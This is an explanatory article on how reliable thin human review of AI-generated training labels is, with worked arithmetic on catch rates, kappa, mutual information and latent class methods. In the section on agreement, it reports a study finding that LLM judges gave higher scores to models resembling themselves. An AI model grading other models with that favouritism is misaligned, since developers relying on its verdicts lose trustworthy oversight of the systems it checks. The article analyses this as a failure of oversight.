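# How reliable is thin human oversight of synthetic data and AI feedback?

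## What is thin human oversight in a data pipeline?

Human oversight of AI-produced data is thin when people check few of the items, or give each item they check little time or independent thought. Thin oversight has spread because AI models now prepare much of the data that developers use to train and test other AI models. A model may write a question, write two answers to it, pick the better answer, and later grade the system that learned from the pair. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on training language models, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert defines synthetic data broadly, as any training data that comes partly from another AI model. People still take part in this work, but often they only look at a sample or quickly approve labels that a model has already filled in.

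Cost is a large part of the reason human oversight is thin. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of one from a leading AI model at less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent. At those prices, if a human check costs as much as a human label, checking one in every 130 synthetic examples roughly doubles the price of the dataset.

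### An item's path through the pipeline

Banerjee and colleagues built a pipeline small enough to follow from end to end. They gave one model a randomly chosen persona, and it wrote a short conversation ending in two candidate replies. A second, larger model compared the two replies 32 times, in shuffled order, and the reply with more votes went into the dataset as the better one. This verdict is a model label, meaning a label, score or preference that an AI model gives to an item. The pipeline produced about 105,000 labelled conversations for a helpfulness task and 110,000 for a summarisation task. The team trained several models on them and had a third model grade the results against reference answers.

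Humans checked the grading model but not the labelling model, whose verdicts shaped the training. Two authors labelled the same 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the grading model on 66% to 78% of them. They agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summarisation ones. The labelling model was tested only for consistency. On average, 91.9% of its 32 votes on a helpfulness pair went to the winner, and 88.1% on a summarisation pair. A model that always favoured the longer reply would vote the same way all 32 times, and Banerjee and colleagues warn that such consistency does not show agreement with human preferences.

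The verdicts in this pipeline are preference labels, which record which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Lambert points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the other, and that both may be wrong. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reproduces the full instruction for producing these labels. The judging model reads the user's prompt and both responses, weighs helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it applies, creativity, and returns the letter A or B. A reviewer, meaning a person who checks, corrects or approves model labels, has to repeat the whole comparison to verify that letter.

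Preference labels often go on to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. In the standard version, which Lambert derives step by step, the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

Here r_c is the score of the chosen response and r_r is the score of the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A wrong preference label swaps the two responses, so training pushes their scores in the wrong direction.

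Developers then use the scores to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a model on example answers. They then collect human comparisons of its outputs, train a reward model on those comparisons, and adjust the language model until it produces responses with high scores. (Banerjee and colleagues instead used direct preference optimisation, which trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.) Reinforcement learning from AI feedback follows the same steps, but an AI model makes the comparisons. According to Lambert, the earliest documented large-scale example is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model chose between two responses based on written principles.

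Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. The rule comes from informal debate rather than measurement. If it holds, it matters a good deal for oversight, because random errors tend to cancel out over many items and a consistent bias does not.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs, either to label training data or to evaluate a finished system. In published research on text generation, LLM judges have become more common than human evaluation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found LLM judges in 46% of the 2025 papers they analysed and human evaluation in 43%. Only 16% of that year's papers compared the LLM's judgments with human ones.

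### Where people enter

A single project may use people at several points:

- They write seed examples, such as a list of questions, from which a model generates variations.
- They spot-check a sample. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) suggests human review of a subset as a way to estimate how much of the data is right, with stricter generation rules if the share is too low.
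- They approve or edit labels. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 257 papers, reviewers checked every tag that the models had proposed against the source text and looked for relevant ones that the models had missed.
- They settle disagreements. Yang and colleagues, who used models to extract information from 14,171 papers, had two researchers label each paper in a sample of 110 and gave disputed cases to a third.
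- They validate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with their own, as Banerjee and colleagues did. Developers then rely on the judge for everything outside the sample, so a mistake at this point travels far.

### Few items, or little judgement per item

Human review can be thin because it covers little of the data. Banerjee and colleagues independently judged each comparison they checked, but they checked 50 per task, and the grading model made 2,048 comparisons for every model they trained.

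Oversight can also be thin in judgement, when a reviewer opens every item but decides almost nothing. The extreme case is rubber-stamping, where the reviewer approves model labels without making a judgement that could have led to rejecting them. How much the reviewer decides depends heavily on whether they see the model's label. In blind review they judge the item without it, and in shown-label review they see it before or during the judgement. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a small trial of both. Two annotators first reviewed 40 text fragments with a model's sentiment and emotion labels shown, correcting those they disagreed with. They agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they then labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The extra time may reflect more thought per item, or partly just more data entry,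 since a shown label that looks right needs no keystroke. The trial was too small to separate these explanations.

High coverage does not guarantee much judgement. The reviewers of the 257 papers covered the whole collection, compared each tag with its definition, and wrote down the reasons for their corrections. The description "all labels human-reviewed" would also have been true if a hurried team had approved the same 257 sets of tags in an afternoon.

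Published descriptions often don't make clear which of these happened. In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues examined 52 papers on producing synthetic text. People evaluated the data in 32 of them, and 17 of those gave no basic details of the evaluators' demographics, training, background or identity. Workloads ranged from at most 10 examples per rater in one paper to 1,000 items in another. The problem extends beyond AI research. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers 93 papers on using language models to label data in computational social science, and a large fraction of them recommend the practice without rigorous validation.

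### How practitioners check synthetic data

Developers seem to check data even more loosely, judging from interviews in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). Between May and August 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 practitioners who build generative AI and 10 experts in responsible AI. The most common check was manual inspection, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One practitioner looked at examples every few weeks. Another would generate a dataset and scroll through it to see whether it made sense and followed the instructions.

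Scrolling catches some errors. The practitioner who worked this way once wanted prompts about a range of social and cultural identities for a safety test, and found that all the responses were about tacos. One example in the model's instructions had mentioned Mexican food. Scrolling reveals a fault like this because it appears in every item, but it can easily miss a fault that affects one item in ten and takes a minute's thought to notice.

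Other methods were rarer. A few practitioners ran small studies with experts such as doctors, or trained a model on a small synthetic batch to see whether its performance improved. One team sorted outputs by the generating model's own confidence score and counted anything above 90% as high quality. The practitioner who described this acknowledged that the logic was circular. Hand-written seed examples gave only partial control. One practitioner used a model to generate synonyms for words in a list of adversarial test prompts, and the results for "red" included both colours and words closer to "bloody". The practitioner did not know whether the dataset also contained political or racist readings of the word.

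The practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed blamed scale and deadlines for thin oversight. In one organisation, dozens of teams evaluated models every week, at volumes that human reviewers could not score. Companies prioritised producing data over validating it; as one participant said, "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now". The study covered nineteen practitioners, all based in the United States and most of them working with text, so it cannot establish how common each habit is, and the interviews are now more than two years old. Still, they show that "a human checked the data" can mean very little checking. Some developers plan their human input far more deliberately. For example, the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, combined human-verified labels with a much larger set of labels from models.

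### Scoring the labels and the reviewer

Measuring how much a check helps requires a way to score labels. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference label, which an evaluator treats as correct and many papers call a gold label. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a project that generates preference pairs for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, the reference was the majority vote of three human annotators. The synthetic labels matched it on 73.3% of pairs before filtering and 84.6% after. Human reference labels can also be wrong. The two annotators in Banerjee and colleagues' study disagreed on 40% of the summarisation comparisons, so at least one of them was wrong on each of those, if there was a right answer.

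Accuracy also misleads when one class is rare. Suppose 95 out of 100 messages are harmless. A model that labels every message harmless is 95% accurate but finds no harmful ones. Sensitivity and specificity reveal this problem by measuring each class separately. If harmful messages are the class of interest, sensitivity is the share of harmful messages that the model labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless messages that it labels harmless. The model in this example has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%.

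Measuring both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections requires a sample of what the model accepted and a sample of what it rejected. Yang and colleagues drew their 110 papers from those that a majority of their models had classed as text-generation research, so that sample could not show how many such papers the models had wrongly rejected. To check this, they drew another 120 from the rejected papers, and both annotators agreed with the rejection in 117 cases.

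Sensitivity and specificity can also describe a reviewer who checks a model's labels, with wrong labels in place of harmful messages. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false overturn rate, or one minus the specificity, is the share of right labels that the reviewer rejects or changes. A reviewer who approves every label has a catch rate and a false overturn rate of zero.

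Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 replies, half acceptable and half unacceptable. A model labels them all and gets 90% of each class right, so it makes 10,000 errors, 5,000 in each class. A reviewer who doesn't see the model's labels gets 85% of each class right, and would make 15,000 errors across the whole dataset.

Replacing the model's labels with the reviewer's would therefore leave the dataset with 5,000 more errors. The reviewer can still be useful, because a person who is less accurate overall may be right on some of the items that the model gets wrong. Research on scalable oversight starts from a similar imbalance between reviewer and model, and looks for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well unaided. In practice, reviewers seldom replace every label. They approve some and overturn others, often with the model's answer in front of them and often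 for only a fraction of the items.

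## How much does a reviewer add to a label a model has already given?

A reviewer corrects some wrong labels but also changes some right ones. Whether review improves the dataset overall depends on the model's accuracy *a*, the reviewer's catch rate *c* and their false overturn rate *f*.

Take a task with two classes, so that rejecting a wrong label leaves the right one. After review, the right labels are those the reviewer left alone, a share of *a*(1 − *f*), plus the wrong ones they caught, a share of (1 − *a*)*c*:

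accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting the model's own accuracy *a* leaves the change that the reviewer made, (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*. The change is positive only if

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a model label is right. A model with 90% accuracy gives nine right labels for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false overturn rate. At 95% accuracy the multiple is 19, and at 99% it is 99. (With more than two classes, a reviewer can swap one wrong label for another, and *c* should then count only the errors that end up right.)

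A reviewer can meet this condition while missing most of the errors. For example, a reviewer who overturns a label only when certain might catch 40% of the errors and change 2% of the correct labels. The ratio of these two rates is 20, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92.2%.

Real reviewers can also fall short of the ratio the rule requires. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human judgements on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks, such as checking facts and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Three people judged each item without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. That answer was right on 62.5% of items, while Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The humans were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. That gives a catch rate of about 37% and a false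 overturn rate of about 24%, a ratio of 1.5 where the rule requires 1.9. Letting the humans overrule the model everywhere would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

### The same reviewer, blind and copying

In the running example of 100,000 replies, the model is 90% accurate and the reviewer 85%. We assume for now that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the right answer, the model's label carries no further information about the reviewer's.

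The reviewer first works blind, and disagrees with 15% of the model's 90,000 right labels (13,500) and 85% of its 10,000 wrong ones (8,500). That makes 22,000 disagreements, so the reviewer and the model agree on 78% of items. If every disagreement overturns the model's label, the dataset ends up with 90,000 − 13,500 + 8,500 = 85,000 right labels. The ratio *c*/*f* is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, well below nine.

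Now suppose the same person sees the model's labels, copies a random 90% of them, and judges the other 10% as carefully as before. The catch rate falls to 8.5% and the false overturn rate to 1.5%. The reviewer flags 2,200 labels, of which 850 are wrong and 1,350 are right. The reviewer now agrees with the model on 97.8% of labels, and the dataset has 90,000 − 1,350 + 850 = 89,500 right labels.

Final accuracy rises from 85% to 89.5% because the reviewer overturns fewer labels, but it is still below the 90% that the model would have reached with no review. Copying reduces the catch rate and the false overturn rate by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 5.7 and each overturn is as likely to do harm as before. A team that compared only the finished datasets would wrongly conclude that showing the labels had improved the reviewer's judgment.

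### Kappa goes up

Teams usually report agreement, often corrected for chance. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives an example of why the correction is needed. In a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 referred to the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked a completely different set of 200 would still agree on about 98% of the text.

Cohen's kappa is the most familiar correction for two raters. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, defines it as

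κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the gene annotators it would be about zero.

In the running example, the model and the reviewer each label half of the replies acceptable. Two raters who did that at random would agree on half of the items (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.56 for blind review and (0.978 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.96 for the copying reviewer.

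According to Artstein, computational linguists now largely accept annotation as reliable if it scores above 0.8. The copying reviewer scores well above that threshold, and the blind reviewer scores below it.

### Information goes down

A better measure of what the reviewer adds is conditional mutual information, which is the information that the reviewer's verdict gives about the right answer once the model label is known. It is a difference between two uncertainties:

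I(truth; reviewer | model) = H(truth | model) − H(truth | model, reviewer)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If a label has probability *p* of being wrong, the entropy is

h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Before any review, each model label has a 10% chance of being wrong, whichever class it names. The uncertainty is h(0.10) = 0.469 bits per item.

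Blind review sorts the labels into two piles:

- The reviewer agrees with 78,000 labels, of which 1,500 are wrong. That is 1.9%, with an entropy of 0.137 bits.
- The reviewer disputes 22,000 labels, of which 8,500 are wrong. That is 38.6%, with an entropy of 0.962 bits.

The average uncertainty over both piles is 0.78 × 0.137 + 0.22 × 0.962 = 0.319 bits per item, so review has removed 0.469 − 0.319 = 0.150 bits per item.

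The copying reviewer produces a very different pair of piles:

- They approve 97,800 labels, of which 9,150 are wrong. That is 9.4%, with an entropy of 0.448 bits.
- They dispute 2,200 labels, of which 850 are wrong. That is again 38.6%, or 0.962 bits.

The average is 0.978 × 0.448 + 0.022 × 0.962 = 0.460 bits, and the gain is only 0.009 bits per item.

A dispute is as informative as it was before, since 38.6% of disputed labels are wrong with either reviewer, but an approval is now almost uninformative. A label that the blind reviewer approved had a 1.9% chance of being wrong, while one that the copying reviewer approved has a 9.4% chance, barely below the 10% it started with. The information falls by more than nine-tenths when the reviewer copies nine labels in ten because nobody can tell the genuine approvals from the copies.

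This way of counting comes from decision theory. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the marginal value of a signal as how much it can reduce expected loss, if used optimally, below what the decision-maker could already achieve. A signal that largely repeats existing evidence therefore has little marginal value, however accurate it is by itself. They show that for yes-or-no questions scored by log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities heavily, the value of a signal is its mutual information with the truth. They mostly study what an AI model adds to a human's knowledge, but the definition applies equally well to what a human adds to a model's.

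### Why agreement cannot stand in for information

The table compares six reviewers who each go through all 100,000 model labels.

| Reviewer | Agreement | Kappa | Labels disputed | Errors among them | Information (bits per item) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 0.80 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.469 |
| 85% accurate, blind, independent errors | 78% | 0.56 | 22,000 | 8,500 | 0.150 |
| 85% accurate, blind, overlapping errors | 85% | 0.70 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 0.057 |
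| 85% accurate, copies 90% of labels | 97.8% | 0.96 | 2,200 | 850 | 0.009 |
| Copies every label | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.00 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

If a model labels 90% of items correctly, a reviewer who is always right agrees with it on 90% of items. Any higher agreement means the reviewer has approved some errors. A reviewer who ignores the items adds no information, whether they toss a coin, which gives a kappa of about 0 with the model, or copy the model's labels, which gives a kappa of 1. A kappa between 0 and 1 doesn't show which kind of reviewer produced it.

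In the third row, the reviewer's errors and the model's are no longer conditionally independent. The reviewer is still 85% accurate and works blind, but struggles with many of the same replies as the model and catches only half of its errors. Agreement rises from 78% to 85%, while the information falls by more than half. Copying and shared difficulty can therefore both make agreement misleading, and blind review prevents only copying.

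*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI models that check other AI models. It proposes measuring the similarity between language models by how far their mistakes overlap, and finds that LLM judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them in this way. Measuring this overlap requires reference labels, which is presumably one reason plain agreement remains popular.

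Chance correction does not remove agreement that comes from copying, because kappa removes only the agreement expected if each rater assigned their usual mix of labels at random. A reviewer who copies the model's labels agrees with it item by item, just as a reviewer with the same knowledge would. Artstein treats agreement as a sign of reliability only if the raters worked independently, and reliability is necessary for correct labels but does not guarantee them.

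*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares a language-model labelling pipeline with three domain experts. The pipeline agreed with the experts on 95.7% of labels, and the experts agreed with one another on 92.6%. The paper concludes that the pipeline's labels are comparable in quality to the experts'. That inference is reasonable if the experts judged independently of the pipeline's output, but weak otherwise. The paper also reports an adjusted kappa because most of its labels fell into one class, which lowers ordinary kappa. This adjustment doesn't correct for reviewers copying the pipeline's labels. In the running example, where the classes are balanced, the copying reviewer would score 0.96 on the adjusted measure too.

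Agreement is still useful to measure because, as James notes, low agreement can point to vague instructions, poor training or a subjective task, all of which a team would want to know about before labelling at scale. Comparing the labels of two people working blind can reveal these problems, but they mostly stay hidden when the comparison is between a model and someone who has seen its label.

### What a less accurate reviewer is good for

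The blind reviewer in the running example provides 0.150 bits of information per item, but the dataset gets worse if their verdict always replaces the model's label. When the two disagree, the model is right on 13,500 of the 22,000 replies, or 61%. Without further information about those replies, the best policy is to keep every model label.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of an extra signal as the best payoff achievable with it minus the best payoff achievable without it. If each right label earns one point, the best use of the blind verdicts scores 90%, the same as ignoring them, so their value by this measure is zero. But the value depends on the available choices, and a team can do more with a disputed label than keep or flip it.

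Disputes could go to a second reviewer. Suppose this reviewer, also blind and 85% accurate, judges only the 22,000 disputed replies and settles each one. The odds that the model is right in a dispute are now 13,500 to 8,500, or 1.6. This reviewer's ratio of 5.7 is far above that, so the break-even rule favours following them. They settle 18,700 disputes correctly. Adding the 76,500 replies that the model and the first reviewer both labelled correctly gives 95,200, or 95.2% accuracy. With 22,000 extra judgements, two people who are each less accurate than the model have removed about half of its errors. If the first reviewer had been the copying one, the second would judge only 2,200 replies and raise accuracy to 90.5%.

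The 95.2% is probably optimistic, since disputed replies tend to be hard and the second reviewer may do worse on them than on the average reply. But a reviewer who gets more than 61% of the disputed replies right still improves on leaving the model labels in place.

Alternatively, the team can discard whatever the first reviewer disputes. This leaves 78,000 labels that are 98.1% accurate after blind review, or 97,800 that are 90.6% accurate after copying. Discarding throws away 13,500 correct labels in the blind case, and it may leave the dataset short of difficult examples.

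Both methods depend on how far the errors of human and model overlap. Shi and colleagues measured this directly and found that the humans were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 22% (the humans' 62.5% accuracy multiplied by Sonnet's 34.7% error rate). But the human and model errors overlapped less than those of the two AI models in the study, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.60. Someone who always picked the right side when Sonnet and the humans disagreed would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

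Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules for choosing between the human and model labels, most of them based on how confident the humans and the model were, across 260 combinations of dataset and method. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after the fact, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. The 78.0% is therefore a ceiling that the study found no reliable way to approach. A second person reviewing the disputed items might do better than a confidence score, because they would bring new evidence about each item.

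Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when human and AI errors are negatively correlated, meaning that each tends to be right where the other is wrong. The errors that Shi and colleagues measured were positively correlated, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

A team can also test whether reviewers add information before designing a workflow around them. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test for whether a person's predictions reflect expertise that no algorithm could replicate. In its medical case, an algorithmic risk score was highly competitive with physicians' assessments. The paper still argues for keeping experts involved, even where an algorithm easily outperforms them. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a workflow to benefit from an expert,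 because someone still has to find a way to use what the expert knows.

### When the target is human opinion

The arithmetic so far applies only when each item has a right label. Many labelling tasks have no right label, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive or which of two replies is friendlier. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic and 40% would not. If a model labels it toxic and a reviewer rejects the label, neither has made a mistake, and the catch rate is undefined for that item. The dataset should record the spread of opinion, and the reviewer's judgment is a single sample from it.

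Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat this as an estimation problem. Their target is the average judgement of a group, for example the share of women who would find a comment toxic. When *k* people or models predict that share and a team averages the predictions, the expected squared error is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / *k*

V is the variance of a single prediction around its average error, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different predictors. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows.

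They tested this on 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group. A single model prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' labels. This result reflects the noise in small samples as much as the model's accuracy. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, the average of five yes-or-no labels typically misses that share by about 22 percentage points, and the average of fifty by about 7. If the model's prediction is as accurate as the average of four human labels, adding one more person's honest opinion, suitably weighted, reduces the expected squared error by only about a fifth. The case for asking people is stronger for small or rarely represented groups, where the model's bias is likely to be larger, and when the people concerned have a claim to be consulted.

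An average can also hide disagreement. On a five-point scale, a mean of three may come from general indifference or from a group split between one and five. According to the same paper, recovering the full distribution is harder than estimating its mean.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether a model fits into a group of people who disagree. They replaced each human annotator in turn with the model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that handles any number of raters and missing labels. If alpha hardly changes, the model counts as interchangeable with a person. The model passed on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a set of political fact-checks (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result fails to establish equivalence, but it doesn't show that the model differs from the people. Even a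 pass doesn't show that the model shares the opinions of the person it replaced, because the group's overall agreement can stay the same when those opinions differ.

Many tasks lie between fact and opinion, and on those some of a model's apparent errors come from ambiguity in the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate how many by giving the model's instructions to two annotators who had no part in making the reference labels. Suppose the model is one grade off on 20% of essays and the annotators on 10%. Their formula attributes 10/(10 + 20), or a third, of the model's errors to the task and the rest to the model. This split is rough. If the annotators were also off on 20%, the formula would still attribute half of the errors to the model, even though people with the same instructions did no better. Xu, Liu and colleagues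 are still right to warn that pushing a model to agree more closely with the reference labels than the task allows can teach it the quirks of the people who wrote those labels.

Copying the model's label does particular damage when the labels are meant to record opinion, because it erases disagreement. Suppose 60% of people find a comment toxic and the model has labeled it "toxic". If reviewers copy that label nine times in ten and otherwise give their own view, 96% of them will approve it, and the dataset will show a near-consensus even though the public is divided.

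## Can reviewers' accuracy be estimated without knowing the right answers?

A team can measure catch rates and false overturn rates only where it has reference labels, and most pipelines have few. Statisticians can partly solve this problem when several raters, whether people or models, label the same items, because the pattern of agreement between raters can be used to estimate how accurate each one is. But the standard methods assume conditional independence, meaning that among items with the same true label, one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. Reviewers who copy a model's labels break that assumption, and the methods then overestimate the accuracy of both the reviewers and the model.

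### The Dawid-Skene method

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of people who fill in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. The method has three ingredients:

- Every item has a true label, which nobody observes.
- Each class makes up some share of the items, known as its prevalence.
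- Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of every label they might choose for each true class. With two classes, this amounts to the rater's sensitivity and specificity.

Anyone who knew the prevalences and confusion matrices could work out the probable true label of an item with Bayes' rule. They would multiply the prevalence of each class by the probability that the raters would vote as they did if the item belonged to it. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to class 1 and 80% to class 2. Two raters label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. The probabilities of those three votes are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 if the item belongs to class 1, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 if it belongs to class 2:

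class 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

class 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of class 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though it got the most votes. Class 1 is rare, and the two raters who chose it often choose it by mistake.

In practice nobody knows the confusion matrices either. Dawid and Skene estimated them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It can start from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

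- The M-step estimates the prevalences and confusion matrices as if the current guesses were right.
- The E-step puts those estimates into Bayes' rule to give each item a new probability of belonging to each class.

The next M-step counts an item with a 90% chance of being positive as nine-tenths of a positive item and one-tenth of a negative one. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

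*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) includes a dataset small enough to follow by hand. Three radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether each man had thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The table shows every combination of verdicts and the result of one round of the algorithm.

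| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men | Majority vote | Probability of thickening after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1,513 | no | 0.03% |
| no | no | yes | 21 | no | 10% |
| no | yes | no | 59 | no | 2% |
| yes | no | no | 23 | no | 10% |
| no | yes | yes | 11 | yes | 90% |
| yes | no | yes | 19 | yes | 98% |
| yes | yes | no | 12 | yes | 90% |
| yes | yes | yes | 34 | yes | over 99.9% |

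By majority vote, 76 men have the condition. Reader 2 said no to 19 of them, so the first M-step estimates that Reader 2 misses 25% of cases, compared with 14% for Reader 1 and 16% for Reader 3. Reader 2 also said yes to 59 of the other 1,616 men, more than twice as many as either of the other readers. The E-step therefore gives a lone yes from Reader 2 less weight than one from Reader 1 or 3, which is why the probabilities are 2% and 10%.

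The probabilities for all 1,692 men add up to 79.7 expected cases, of which Reader 2 missed 23.6. The next M-step therefore raises Reader 2's estimated miss rate to 30%. In Walter and Irwig's final estimates, the three readers miss about 24%, 36% and 25% of cases.

These estimates are rough, because only about 90 of the men seem to have had the condition. The standard error of Reader 2's miss rate is 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig say Reader 2's poor result could mean that Reader 2 is less accurate or applies different criteria, or that Readers 1 and 3 make the same mistakes as each other. These explanations can't be told apart from the labels alone.

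### Difficult items and careless raters

Dawid-Skene gives a rater the same error rates on every item in a class. GLAD, a method from 2009, also estimates how difficult each item is. With two classes, it sets the probability that a rater labels an item correctly at

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β is the easiness of the item. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, but only 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25. GLAD can therefore explain why raters tend to fail on the same hard items. However, β is always positive, so a rater with any positive ability beats a coin toss on every item. GLAD has no way to represent an item that misleads most raters in the same direction.

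MACE, from 2013, was designed for paid online labelling, where some workers click through tasks without reading them. It assumes that, for each item, a worker either gives the right label or picks one out of habit, regardless of the item. If a worker gives every item the same label, MACE learns to ignore that worker's labels.

Copying a model's labels is a different kind of carelessness. Copied labels change from item to item and are mostly right, so people who copy agree with each other. MACE counts this agreement as a sign of competence.

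### What agreement leaves out

Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. The copying reviewer in the running example shows that high agreement is not sufficient. In a more extreme case, two people who answer every yes-or-no question wrong agree perfectly, and correcting for chance does not lower their agreement score.

Nor is high agreement necessary. Suppose 95% of items belong to one class, and two raters each label 90% of both classes correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of items, but their kappa is only about 0.25, because chance could account for most of that agreement. (Passonneau and Carpenter put the kappa in this example at −0.05, because they use the raters' 90% accuracy as their rate of agreement.)

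Passonneau and Carpenter tested Dawid-Skene on a dataset of word meanings. Trained students had read about 1,000 sentences for each word and chosen the dictionary sense that fitted. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was below 0.5 for about half of the 45 words. The researchers then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 online workers. For 42 of the 45 words, Dawid-Skene gave 80% of the inferred labels a probability above 99%.

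The online labels cost 33 cents per sentence, compared with 70 cents for the students'. Biased workers also contributed useful information. For example, when one worker chose the first listed sense of "help", the right answer was often the sixth, and the method could learn to correct for this.

The study had no answer key to check the 99% against, so the figure is only as reliable as the assumption that raters' errors are independent. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that uncertainty grows when raters' responses are correlated, for example because some items are harder than others. The assumption was at least plausible for their online workers, who had no model label to copy.

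### Counting the unknowns

Even if raters' errors are independent, their labels may not contain enough information to determine each rater's accuracy. When a model and one reviewer sort the same replies into acceptable and unacceptable, their verdicts fill a table with four cells. The cells add up to a known total, so the table supplies only three independent quantities. That is too few to determine the five unknowns: two error rates for the model, two for the reviewer, and the share of replies that are acceptable.

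In the running example, the model and the blind reviewer agree on 78% of replies. They would agree that often if either one were 90% accurate and the other 85%, or if the reviewer were perfect and the model were right 78% of the time.

The statisticians Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that testing the same two raters on a second population can supply the missing information. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* (De Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues, 2019) lists three conditions: the prevalence must differ between the populations, each rater must have the same error rates in both, and the raters' errors must be conditionally independent. A third rater can take the place of the second population.

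| Design, with two classes | Observed quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one population | 15 | 9 |

Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, give the general rule. With *R* raters, the number of populations *S* must satisfy

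*S* ≥ *R* / (2^(*R*−1) − 1)

The analyst also has to assume that raters do better than chance. Otherwise the data would fit equally well if every true label were reversed and every rater were usually wrong.

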